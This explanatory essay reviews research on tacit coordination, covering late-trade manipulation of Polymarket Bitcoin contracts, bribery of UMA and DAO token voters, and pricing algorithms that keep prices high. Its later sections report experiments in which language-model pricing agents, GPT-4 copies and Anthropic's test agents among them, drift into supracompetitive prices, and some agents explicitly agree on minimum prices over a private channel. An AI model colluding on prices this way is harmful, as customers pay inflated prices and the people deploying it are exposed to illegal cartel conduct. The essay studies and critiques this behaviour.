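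The price also tended to move partway back. If late buyers know something about Bitcoin, the price should stay where they push it. After the launch, about a tenth of the movement in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the close rounds, whereas no such reversal occurred in 2025. Most of the average movement lasted, so many of these late trades were presumably ordinary.

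### Favourites that lost

To find out whether pushes changed results, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in the last ten seconds of each round by the typical flow in an earlier slice of the same round. The ratio was about 0.9 in the median round. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of the 16,073 rounds, as manipulated. The ratio in those rounds was at least 16.

The cutoff is a convention, so the rounds labelled "manipulated" are only suspicious. But the ratio doesn't use the price of the contract or the result of the bet, and the suspicious rounds were more common at night and at weekends, when manipulation would be easier because fewer people trade and a given sum moves the price further.

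The researchers then looked at what happened when the late flow went against the side that bettors thought would win:

| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the end | Favourite lost in suspicious rounds, when pushed against | Favourite lost in normal rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 54% | 9% |
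| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

In the 304 rounds in the last row, somebody traded heavily against a side whose market price implied at least a 90% chance of winning, yet that side lost about a third of the time.

I think this comparison is partly circular. Dai and colleagues say it isn't, because they chose the rounds by the size of the late flow and not by its direction, but the table then sorts the rounds by direction. If bad news about Bitcoin arrives seconds before the end and everyone sells, the price falls and a favourite that needed it to stay up loses, even without manipulation. The researchers acknowledge this problem in a later test, where they note that a large flow moves the price "whatever its source" and often accompanies news.

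The table shows that late trading decided many bets, but it doesn't show why people traded. The evidence about motive comes from the timing of the launch, the larger jumps in close rounds and the reversals.

### The 821 accounts that won

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can work out what each account won, though not who owns it. Dai and colleagues labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspicious rounds and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Of the 243,155 accounts that traded the contract, 821 met both conditions.

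In two months on one contract, those accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious rounds and only about $90,000 in the other 14,460. Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the suspicious rounds. Everyone else, whom the researchers call retail traders, lost $7.6 million.

The researchers did not match trades on Binance to accounts on Polymarket, so they inferred manipulation from profit alone. They acknowledge that luck or unrelated information could also explain a trader's profit.

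The 821 accounts broke even in normal rounds, but this does little to show that they were manipulating the price, because a group chosen only for its luck would do the same. With more than 240,000 accounts, some would do very well by chance in any randomly chosen tenth of the rounds. Their luck in the other rounds would be average, so as a group they would roughly break even there.

The retail loss isn't independent evidence either. One trader's gain on Polymarket is another's loss, so removing the winners from any group of traders leaves a group that lost money. With the 821 accounts included, retail traders made about $0.6 million in the suspicious rounds, at the market makers' expense.

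The researchers tried 20 combinations of thresholds. The number of accounts ranged from 151 to 2,276, and their profits in suspicious rounds ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million. This suggests the finding doesn't depend on the particular cutoffs, but every version still selects accounts by profit. The profit figures also don't subtract fees or whatever the pushers lost on their Bitcoin trades.

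### Could the late trading have been hedging?

Heavy trading near the end of a round could be innocent hedging. A market maker that has sold many contracts on a rise will lose money if Bitcoin goes up, so it may buy Bitcoin to protect itself. This buying might push the price high enough for the contracts to pay out, even if nobody intended that.

Dai and colleagues have three replies. The first is that in many of the rounds where the winning side changed, there was almost nothing to hedge. When one side is nearly certain to win, a small movement in Bitcoin hardly affects the contract's value. Yet in these rounds a push overturned the favourite a third of the time.

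Their second reply is that the timing of the buying on Binance doesn't fit steady hedging. In rounds with an upward push, the market makers sold contracts steadily and were short about 1,350 by the start of the last ten seconds. If they had hedged as they sold, buying on Binance should have risen steadily too. But buying and selling there roughly cancelled out for the first 215 seconds, and net buying in the last ten was $1.7 million.

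A market maker might wait until the end to hedge, so the third reply is about the size of the hedge. A trader who is short 1,350 one-dollar contracts can lose at most about $1,350 when the contracts settle, and the researchers think it absurd to hedge that risk with $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

This last argument is weaker than it sounds. With ten seconds left, a tiny movement in Bitcoin's price can make a contract near 50 cents worth a dollar or nothing. In a later sample in the paper, the usual movement in the last ten seconds was about 0.02%. By the standard formula, hedging 1,350 such contracts would then take roughly $2.5 million of Bitcoin. The hedge would take about $170,000 if the favourite were at 99 cents, but more than $1 million at 90 cents. So the first reply works well for the surest favourites and less well for the others.

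A better reason to doubt the hedging explanation is that such a hedge would be self-defeating. A market maker that buys enough Bitcoin to push the price past the threshold causes the loss it was trying to avoid, and then has to sell the Bitcoin as the price falls back. Hedging may well explain some of the late trading, as Dai and colleagues allow, but probably not most of it.

### No test for an agreement

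Dai and colleagues do not test whether the owners of the 821 accounts had an agreement. They do not know how many owners there were, because one trader can hold several accounts. They describe the late trading on Binance as "coordinated with" the accounts' earlier bets, but this means only that the trades and the bets went in the same direction.

The accounts could belong to one firm, a group of friends or hundreds of strangers, and strangers would be enough to produce the pattern. Anyone with enough contracts and money can push the price alone. Everyone else holding the same side then wins without paying for the push or knowing who made it. Some of the winners may just have noticed that late reversals were common and started buying cheap underdogs.

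Strangers would face some problems that a group would not. Each would prefer that someone else pay for the push, and two of them might hold opposite bets and trade against each other. The 821 accounts together lost money in 38% of the suspicious rounds, which is consistent with failed pushes, rival pushes or bad luck.

The public record might allow a partial test. If the same accounts backed the same side much more often than their individual habits would predict, that would suggest a link between them. It wouldn't prove an agreement, because traders acting independently on the same signals would also back the same side.

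### Settling on a minute instead of an instant

An exchange can make a late push less profitable by giving the price more time to move away from the line. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same two-reading rule and attracted plenty of money before the five-minute contract was introduced. But it raised order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and there was no detectable effect on the price and no reversal.

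In the model, a push can decide the result only if earlier trades have left the price near the line. If 30% of orders come from people who know where the price is going, a push can decide the result just over 45% of the time after two earlier orders, but only about 7% of the time after twenty.

Polymarket chose another remedy, the 60-second average. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg covered it on July 15. Polymarket announced the change on July 30, and it took effect on August 14 for both readings.

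Large bursts of late trading still happened, but they stopped deciding bets. In the 79 days before the switch, favourites priced at 90 cents or more lost 27% of the time when pushed against, compared with 0.7% in normal rounds. In the 79 days from August 14, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. (The researchers now measured the favourite's price a minute before the end, when the averaging begins.)

After the switch, the winnings of 921 accounts fell from $7.4 million to about $8,000, and their profit per suspicious round fell from $3,168 to $6. These accounts are a separate group from the 821, although the same rule produced both. Only 323 of the 921 were still trading the contract, so part of the fall reflects people leaving, which manipulators would also do once the profits were gone.

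Averaging may not explain the whole decline, because the overall jump in late order flow had already shrunk from 50% in the spring to 30% in the months before the switch. It fell to 13% afterwards. Publicity may also have deterred some people. But before the switch, the jump was still 3.3 times as large in close rounds, where a push is worth most, as in other rounds, and afterwards there was no detectable difference. Comparing the periods before and after the switch cannot fully separate pushing from hedging, because an average also leaves less to hedge in the last few seconds.

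Manipulators could have responded by spreading their trades over the whole minute. Some order flow moved earlier, but not especially in close rounds. When the researchers used flow over the full minute to identify suspicious rounds, they found that no more money changed hands in those rounds than in normal ones.

That last search also shows roughly how many "manipulators" the profit rule flags when pushing no longer pays. It flagged 184 accounts, which had made $1.1 million in the newly defined suspicious rounds. They had made another $3.5 million in normal rounds, so many were probably just good traders. People were also betting about a third less per round by then, and adjusting for that would raise the $1.1 million to roughly $1.8 million. On this crude comparison, luck and ordinary skill could explain perhaps a quarter of the $7.4 million.

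## Bribes offered to anonymous voters in blockchain systems

A price feed can settle a bet on Bitcoin's price, but no instrument can measure whether two governments have agreed on a deal. For such questions, somebody proposes an answer to Polymarket's settlement system and posts a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody objects in time. If people dispute it twice, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Disputes are rare, and Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes compared with 159,447 proposed answers.

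The voters are anonymous, and each token counts as one vote. The system pays voters for agreeing with each other, because there is no way to check which answer is right except the vote itself. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their deposited tokens to voters on the winning side. The designers hope that the truth will be the focal point, meaning the answer voters expect each other to give. But the same payments would support a false answer if voters expected each other to give it.

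### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a way to exploit such a system and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. P is the ordinary reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small amount added to it.

Suppose the reward is $10. A briber who wants a false answer to win promises $11 to everyone who votes for it, payable only if it loses. The payoffs are then:

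| | The truth wins | The false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | $10 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer | $11 (the bribe) | $10 (the ordinary reward) |

A voter who expects the truth to win earns $11 by voting false and $10 by voting true. A voter who expects the false answer to win earns $10 by voting false and nothing by voting true. Voting false therefore pays more whatever the others do, except for a voter whose single vote decides the result, who gets $10 either way. If everyone reasons like this, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

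The voters don't have to talk to each other or want the false result. They don't even have to believe the briber will succeed, because the bribe insures them against his failure. Each responds separately to a public offer, as people do to a bounty. They do know the answer is false, so they aren't unwitting participants.

### Doubts, loyalty and counter-offers

The attack depends on voters believing that the briber would pay. If they see only a 50% chance of payment, a false vote is worth an average of $5.50 when the truth wins, so a voter who is confident that the others will be honest still earns more on average by voting honestly. But the offer weakens the incentive to be honest, because the truth must now be more than 69% likely to win, rather than more than 50%, before an honest vote earns more on average.

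Buterin answers that a briber can commit the money through a blockchain contract or a trusted escrow provider. With 1,000 voters, the briber's worst case is that 499 accept the bribe and the truth still wins, which costs him $5,489. He has to show that he has this money, even though he expects to keep it.

Voters might also refuse because a scandal would damage the system and make their tokens less valuable. This matters to the voters as a group, but it gives each small voter little reason to refuse. If a false result would halve the value of somebody's $1,000 of tokens, and their vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, voting for the false result costs them 5 cents on average, while the briber is offering an extra dollar. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes the same argument about the miners who maintain a blockchain. It argues that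 an attacker can arrange things so that each miner's choice barely affects the outcome, while most of the loss from a successful attack falls on others.

A large holder is harder to bribe. Someone with $1 million of tokens and a 1 in 10 chance of deciding the vote would lose $50,000 on average, so even an extra $1,000 would not be enough. Spreading votes among more people therefore makes each voter cheaper to bribe, but the briber needs more voters. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) proves that as a system becomes more decentralised, bribery has to operate on a larger scale to succeed.

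Designers can force the briber to offer more by requiring deposits from voters. Buterin describes a version in which the minority loses more the closer the vote is, up to its whole deposit. If the deposit is $1,000, a bribed voter who ends up in a narrow minority needs more than $1,010 to come out ahead, and the briber in the 1,000-voter example has to have about $505,000 available. A successful attack still costs the briber nothing, and honest voters who expect the lie to win now also fear losing their deposits. Buterin suggests that people may have to assume that nobody that rich will attack. In a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he wrote that many such systems can resist attackers up to a certain size but not larger ones.

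Appeals help if voters expect a later round to be honest. In one of Buterin's variants, each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the previous round, so the briber has to corrupt every later round. Buterin thought this fragile because, if an attacker really did pay for one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds would have a reason to go along with the attack. A survey of these markets, *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025), favours larger panels and higher deposits on appeal, which make capture more expensive only when a dispute persists. It also mentions a final appeal to an administrator, who could overrule bribed voters but whom everyone would have to trust.

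A counter-bribe changes the payoffs more. Suppose a defender promises $12 to everyone who votes for the truth if the truth loses. The losing side is then always paid more, so in a large crowd the vote should be close to even. Voting for the truth and voting against it pay the same on average when the truth has a two-thirds chance of winning. If the defender promises $20, that chance rises to about 91%. The attack is no longer free, because either the briber or the defender will have to pay nearly half the voters. But the briber can also raise his offer, and the defender has to find money for a cause that benefits everybody, so free-riding is a problem here too.

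The voters could instead try to cheat the briber by splitting 51 to 49 in favour of the truth, which would earn the group both the ordinary reward and the bribe. Buterin shows that this plan fails because everyone would rather be among the 49, and if enough people switch, the false answer wins.

This analysis assumes that voters care mostly about money. Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that an attacker couldn't be sure of winning.

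### Votes for sale on Arbitrum

Token holders also vote on decisions in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These voters do not have to be paid for matching the majority, so a buyer can rent their votes. The survey *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) describes pools in which holders deposit their tokens and earn fees from people who use the votes. The buyers need no collateral, and holders who doubt that their vote matters can rationally sell it for very little.

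LobbyFi runs a market of this kind for several DAOs, including that of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi sells its whole bloc of votes at a fixed price or by auction. When someone stands to gain from a proposal, LobbyFi generally asks for about 1% of the expected gain.

CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 a user called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million Arbitrum tokens, which were worth more than $6.5 million. The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, a candidate for an oversight committee whose members would earn nearly $100,000 over a year. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes.

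At that price, someone who had deposited 1,000 tokens, worth about $340, would have earned only roughly 50 cents even if LobbyFi took no cut, but they would have given up only a vote they were probably not going to use. There were few sellers, though, since Colebrander and Nave trace LobbyFi's activity in Arbitrum largely to a delegation of 18.9 million tokens.

Schiarizzi lost. A participant in the forum thread *DAO Discussion* pointed out that the bought votes lifted him into the top five of 12 candidates. There were only three seats, but the votes would have won him one if there had been five.

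Later the security firm blockful bought votes through LobbyFi for 1.4 ETH in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. It described the purchase in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* as a stress test and promised to resign if elected. Delegates who had held back their votes then pushed it out of the winning places. This is some evidence that a community can respond in time, but blockful had announced the purchase within minutes, and a real attacker would keep quiet. Entropy, another participant in Arbitrum's governance, accused blockful of creating the risk it wanted a mandate to study.

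An attacker could not take over Arbitrum with bought votes alone. Colebrander and Nave estimate that pushing through a plainly malicious proposal would take about 200 million tokens, while vote markets and lenders could supply about 75 million. LobbyFi's staff also refuse to sell votes on proposals they consider harmful, which is an obstacle for an attacker but depends on the policy of one small company.

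Bribery has probably changed at least one large decision. In 2022 a thief took $80 million from lending pools connected to Tribe DAO, whose members voted to compensate the victims and then narrowly reversed the decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million in total. They publicly offered Tribe's token holders about 10 cents a token, more than $9 million in all, to support repayment, and the holders approved it that September. The bribe helped theft victims seek repayment, so the case also suggests that vote buying doesn't always corrupt. Token holders faced other pressures too, including anger at the reversal, so the money may not have decided the vote.

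### Research on secret bribes and criminal contracts

LobbyFi sells votes openly, so Arbitrum's delegates could see the purchases and debate them. Several opposed a ban, arguing that vote buying would then continue in secret.

Secret vote buying is technically possible. *DAO Decentralization* presents a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", which buys votes while hiding who takes part and pays only those who vote as directed. Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a Dark DAO in Arbitrum, though an effective one would leave few signs.

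Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi found in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016) that blockchain contracts could reward people for leaking secrets and stealing cryptographic keys and, with reliable feeds of outside data, could also reward physical crimes. Such a contract can hold the reward and release it automatically, so a criminal doesn't have to trust the person paying. As with an assassination market, someone still has to confirm that the crime took place, and if voters do this, other people can bribe them to say that it didn't.

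### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. People had bet about $7 million on it. Holders of the UMA token settled the contract as "yes", although the two countries had signed nothing. Polymarket called the result unexpected but did not refund the losers.

Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over 7m Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a researcher who accused one large holder of casting 5 million tokens, 25% of the total, through three accounts to profit from the false result. The figure comes from a social media post. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rogue Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified one "yes" voter with about 1.3 million tokens, which would be 6 or 7% of the same total. It also found that no participant seemed to have made much money.

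A false or at least premature answer won with the help of large holders, but nobody has established why. The accusation was about a large holder's own votes, which didn't require a bribe. The 2025 survey of prediction markets suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when they see large holders backing a wrong answer early on. Each voter who switches is only trying to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. The large early vote is the focal point for this tacit coordination, and hiding votes until the end would weaken it.

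### Few voters, some with bets

A few wallets hold most of the power in these votes. The same survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes in 2025 and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports that nine wallets cast about half the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may hold this power.

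The tokens are also cheap compared with the bets. In May 2026 all the UMA in circulation was worth about $46 million, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026, Barron's). A month later UMA holders had to decide a $345 million contract on peace with Iran. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but the two countries had announced only an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

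Devor examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket contracts that UMA holders had settled. In 36 of them, some voters had bet on the result, and they always voted the way they had bet. They may have voted to win their bets, but honest voters would produce the same pattern, since a person who sincerely thinks the answer is yes will both bet on yes and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes had not changed any outcome.

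Buterin's bribe pays people who vote for the false answer if that answer loses, so it works on small voters who can't affect the result. A bet on the false answer pays only if that answer wins, so it gives voters a reason to lie only if their votes might change the result. Because UMA's voting power is concentrated in a few large holders, UMA is more exposed to the bet than to the bribe.

UMA's voters also argue with one another about disputes on Discord, a chat service, and what they write there can move prices. One $12 million contract was on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. The price of "yes" rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently because someone with about 10% of the votes had announced on Discord that they would vote yes. Then Polymarket stated that there was no consensus of credible reports, dozens of voters switched, and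 "no" won. Anyone who knew about either announcement in advance could have made money from it.

Most disputes probably end with a reasonable answer. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had five language models settle 259 disputed contracts using only information from before the UMA decision. The best model matched the final result 89.6% of the time. This doesn't prove that the models or the voters were right, and the models might have picked up the voters' own arguments from the web. Nor are the mismatches proof of corruption, because many of these questions have no clear answer. For example, one dispute, on a contract with more than $200 million of trading, was about whether the Ukrainian president's dark jacket and trousers counted as a suit.

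Polymarket once refunded traders because it believed UMA's voters had got the answer wrong. A refund doesn't change the voters' rewards, but it can take away the winnings that would make a bribe worth offering. Traders can also go to court. In July 2026, two of them sued Polymarket over a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. The contract had settled as "no", but the traders pointed to a regulatory filing in which Strategy disclosed selling 32 bitcoin in the last week of May, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

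## Pricing software that raises prices without an agreement

Two shops that sell similar goods can both gain if they both charge more than competition would allow. The gain comes from what their customers spend, so nobody has to post a reward for high prices. Sellers have long arranged this by agreeing on prices, which is illegal in most countries. Pricing software might also keep prices high without an agreement, and perhaps without the sellers knowing.

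### When undercutting stops paying

Imagine two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Each morning, each sets either a high price or a low one. A station's profit for the day depends on both choices:

| | The other station charges high | The other station charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | $1,000 | $200 |
| Charge low | $1,500 | $600 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other station charges. So both charge the low price and earn $600 each, which is the competitive outcome. If one company owned both stations, it would charge the high price at both and earn $1,000 from each.

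The stations meet every day, though, and each can see the other's sign. Suppose each charges high as long as both did so the day before, and otherwise charges low for good. A station that cuts its price gains $500 on the first day and loses $400 on every later day. If a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, cutting doesn't pay when:

500 ≤ 400 × δ / (1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56, so any reasonably patient owner will keep the price high without a promise from the other owner. The coordination is tacit because each station's price is the most profitable one given how the other behaves.

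The low prices don't have to last forever. If δ is 0.9, two days of them cost the station that cut its price $684 in today's money, more than the $500 it gained. But the other station has to respond quickly. If it takes k days, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 5/9, so with δ at 0.9, high prices survive a delay of five days but not six. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes most of that delay.

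### How a program can learn to keep prices high

Station owners can work this out by reasoning about each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, is the best-known evidence that simple programs can reach a similar result without such reasoning. In the paper, two programs sold competing products that each cost 1 to make, and each program chose from 15 prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92.

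Each program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged last time (225 rows) and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit that would follow. After each sale, the program updated one cell:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

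Suppose one of the petrol stations uses this rule, and its table lists a price cut as worth $18,000. The station cuts its price, earns $1,500 and starts a permanent price war in which it earns $600 a day. Those later earnings are worth $12,000 when δ is 0.95, so the estimate falls to $17,235. If this happens often enough, the estimate approaches $12,900, well below the $20,000 that comes from high prices every day.

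*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) helps explain how one program comes to respond to the other's price cut. It studies programs that trade in a simulated financial market, but the reasoning also applies to prices. At first both programs choose at random, and a low price, the equivalent of aggressive trading, earns the most against a random opponent. Both then choose low prices, which reduces their estimates of what low prices earn. Occasionally, random experiments lead both to charge high prices at once, and both learn that charging high again after such a day is profitable, so they tend to keep doing it. After a cut, both programs are back in a row of the table where a low price has the highest estimate, so a price war follows.

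Calvano and colleagues' programs captured about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a punishment that kept prices high.

### A punishment that deters the wrong price cut

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got similarly high prices, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then stopped the programs from learning and examined what each had learned.

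When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices returned to their old pattern. The one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still responded with a low price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so the recovery after a cut is weak evidence that the programs were punishing cuts.

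The calculated best response to each program's fixed table earned 17.5% more on average than the program's actual behaviour. In all but one of the pairs, at least one program could have gained by deviating. The high prices lasted because neither program had found the profitable deviation.

These gains are against an opponent that has stopped learning, and a live competitor might adapt and eliminate them. Even so, if each program in the original experiment could earn more by acting differently, its behavior is closer to a shared mistake that benefits both programs than to tacit coordination in the strict sense, though customers pay the same high price either way.

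The researchers then paired programs that had learned separately, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar effect when the programs continued to learn. New pairs at first kept only about 20% of the extra profit, then regained part of what they had lost. The programs had learned to keep prices high with one particular partner, and most of what they had learned did not work with a new one.

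### German petrol stations and the speed of learning

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three colleagues. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but a station's margin didn't change significantly when it adopted the software alone.

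This comparison is informative because software that only predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too. But Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also couldn't see what the programs had learned, or rule out that the stations' owners had changed their strategy when they bought the software.

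The margins took a couple of years to rise, which fits gradual learning but is too fast for the kind in Calvano's experiment. Those programs needed about a million periods, which would take about 114 years at the German stations' rate of roughly one price change an hour.

Frick tested whether a more modern method learns faster. The method uses neural networks instead of a table, so what it learns about one price also informs its estimates for nearby prices. In the same simulated market, the programs could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of the simulations, a one-period price cut wasn't profitable. In the rest, the punishments didn't remove the gain from a cut, but that gain was typically hundredths of a percent.

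That is a large improvement but only a partial answer, because six years is still a long time for a firm to experiment with its prices. The 36% may also be too high, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that longer deviations were often profitable when a one-period price cut was not.

Firms could instead train their programs in a simulation before using them, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds do with trading programs. This would solve the time problem, but a program trained against a simulated competitor would face an unfamiliar one in the real market, and programs that hadn't trained together mostly failed to coordinate. A more basic doubt is whether Q-learning is relevant, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

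### Language models that try to avoid price wars

Large language models avoid most of this difficulty because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each copy received the plans it had written last time and up to 100 periods of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It then wrote new plans and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer program.

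The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and prices were above the competitive level in both. The first version added that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. Prices with the second version averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

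A seller could easily write either version without thinking about competitors. Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and its answer was no. A seller who asked the same question and believed the answer would unknowingly contribute to high prices.

The researchers searched the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans to find out why the prices stayed high. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the next price by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

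So worry about price wars affects the price, but the change of 0.039 is small compared with the 0.2 or more by which prices exceeded the competitive level. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which may account for part of the change.

The models' retaliation was mild too. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, a model whose competitor had charged 10 cents less tended to charge about 1 cent less in the next period. This is consistent with rewards and punishments, as Fish and colleagues say, but a 1-cent response probably wouldn't deter anybody. When one seller used the first version of the instructions and the other used the second, the seller told about undercutting charged less and earned more than its competitor.

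In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. Prices were again well above the competitive level of 1.47, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72, though they were lower than the near-monopoly prices with GPT-4.

### What happens when the sellers differ

Two copies of one model with identical instructions are an easy case for coordination. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

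| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The petrol station example helps explain the second and third rows. An owner with a δ of 0.4 would rather take the $500 now, so the other owner has no reason to keep prices high. An owner who can't see the sign across the road can't respond to a price cut, so the threat of a response doesn't deter the other owner from making one.

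This is a good reason not to apply the 22% to real markets, where sellers use different software and there are often more than four of them. But when a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger tended to lead on price and the smaller to follow, which kept prices almost as high as when the models were equal. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when demand varied at random or one seller had a better product. If many sellers buy the same popular model, the market will look more like the first row than like the more varied markets the researchers tested.

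Language models may coordinate on which markets to serve as well as on price. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided up markets by specialising in different products, without sending each other messages.

### Matching prices on a public board

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the test that comes closest to separating explicit collusion from collusion without an agreement. The AI company put three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit.

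When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is an ordinary cartel that anyone reading the channel would have found.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board where sellers listed what they charged. Anthropic calls this collusion too, and it may be, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Competition can also push sellers of the same product to one price, close to what they paid for it. To tell collusion from competition, we need to know how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price, but Anthropic gives no figures for this or for the number of runs.

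The board may not have been necessary. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice without consulting each other. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their copy of a software project. Sellers that reason identically from the same wholesale price could arrive at the same markup, and removing the board wouldn't prevent that.

### Two ways for trading programs to hold back

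Dou and colleagues simulated a financial market, where placing a small order is the equivalent of charging a high price. Two speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period, and most other traders don't. If the speculators buy heavily, they push the price up towards that value and shrink their own profit. They earn more if both hold back, but either could gain for one period by trading more while the other holds back.

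Q-learning programs played the speculators in 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. They earned more than they would have under competition, in one of two ways depending on how much random trading there was.

When there was little random trading, the last price showed fairly clearly whether both programs had held back. If the price had moved too far, both traded aggressively for a while and then held back again. This works like the price war between the petrol stations.

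When there was a lot of random trading, the price no longer revealed who had done what, so threats couldn't work. The programs still held back because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a large trade earns $300 or loses $100 with equal probability, for an average of $100, while a small trade always earns $60. A program whose first large trade loses $100 may conclude that large trades are bad and stop making them, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. If its first large trade earns $300, it keeps making them and soon corrects its estimate, so only bad luck has a lasting effect. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the threat-based one "artificial intelligence".

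More random trading reduced the extra profit from threats but increased the extra profit from the bias. More patient programs earned more through threats, but patience made little difference to what they earned through the bias. A regulator who tried to weaken the threats by making prices harder to read could therefore strengthen the bias.

These sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so the objection about slow learning applies here too. At one trade a second around the clock, they would take about eight months to 1,600 years.

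In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. He has a point about ordinary usage, particularly for the second mechanism, which involves nothing that most people would call colluding. But Dou and colleagues define collusion by its effects, and the other traders lose money whatever those effects are called.

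### High prices without any threat

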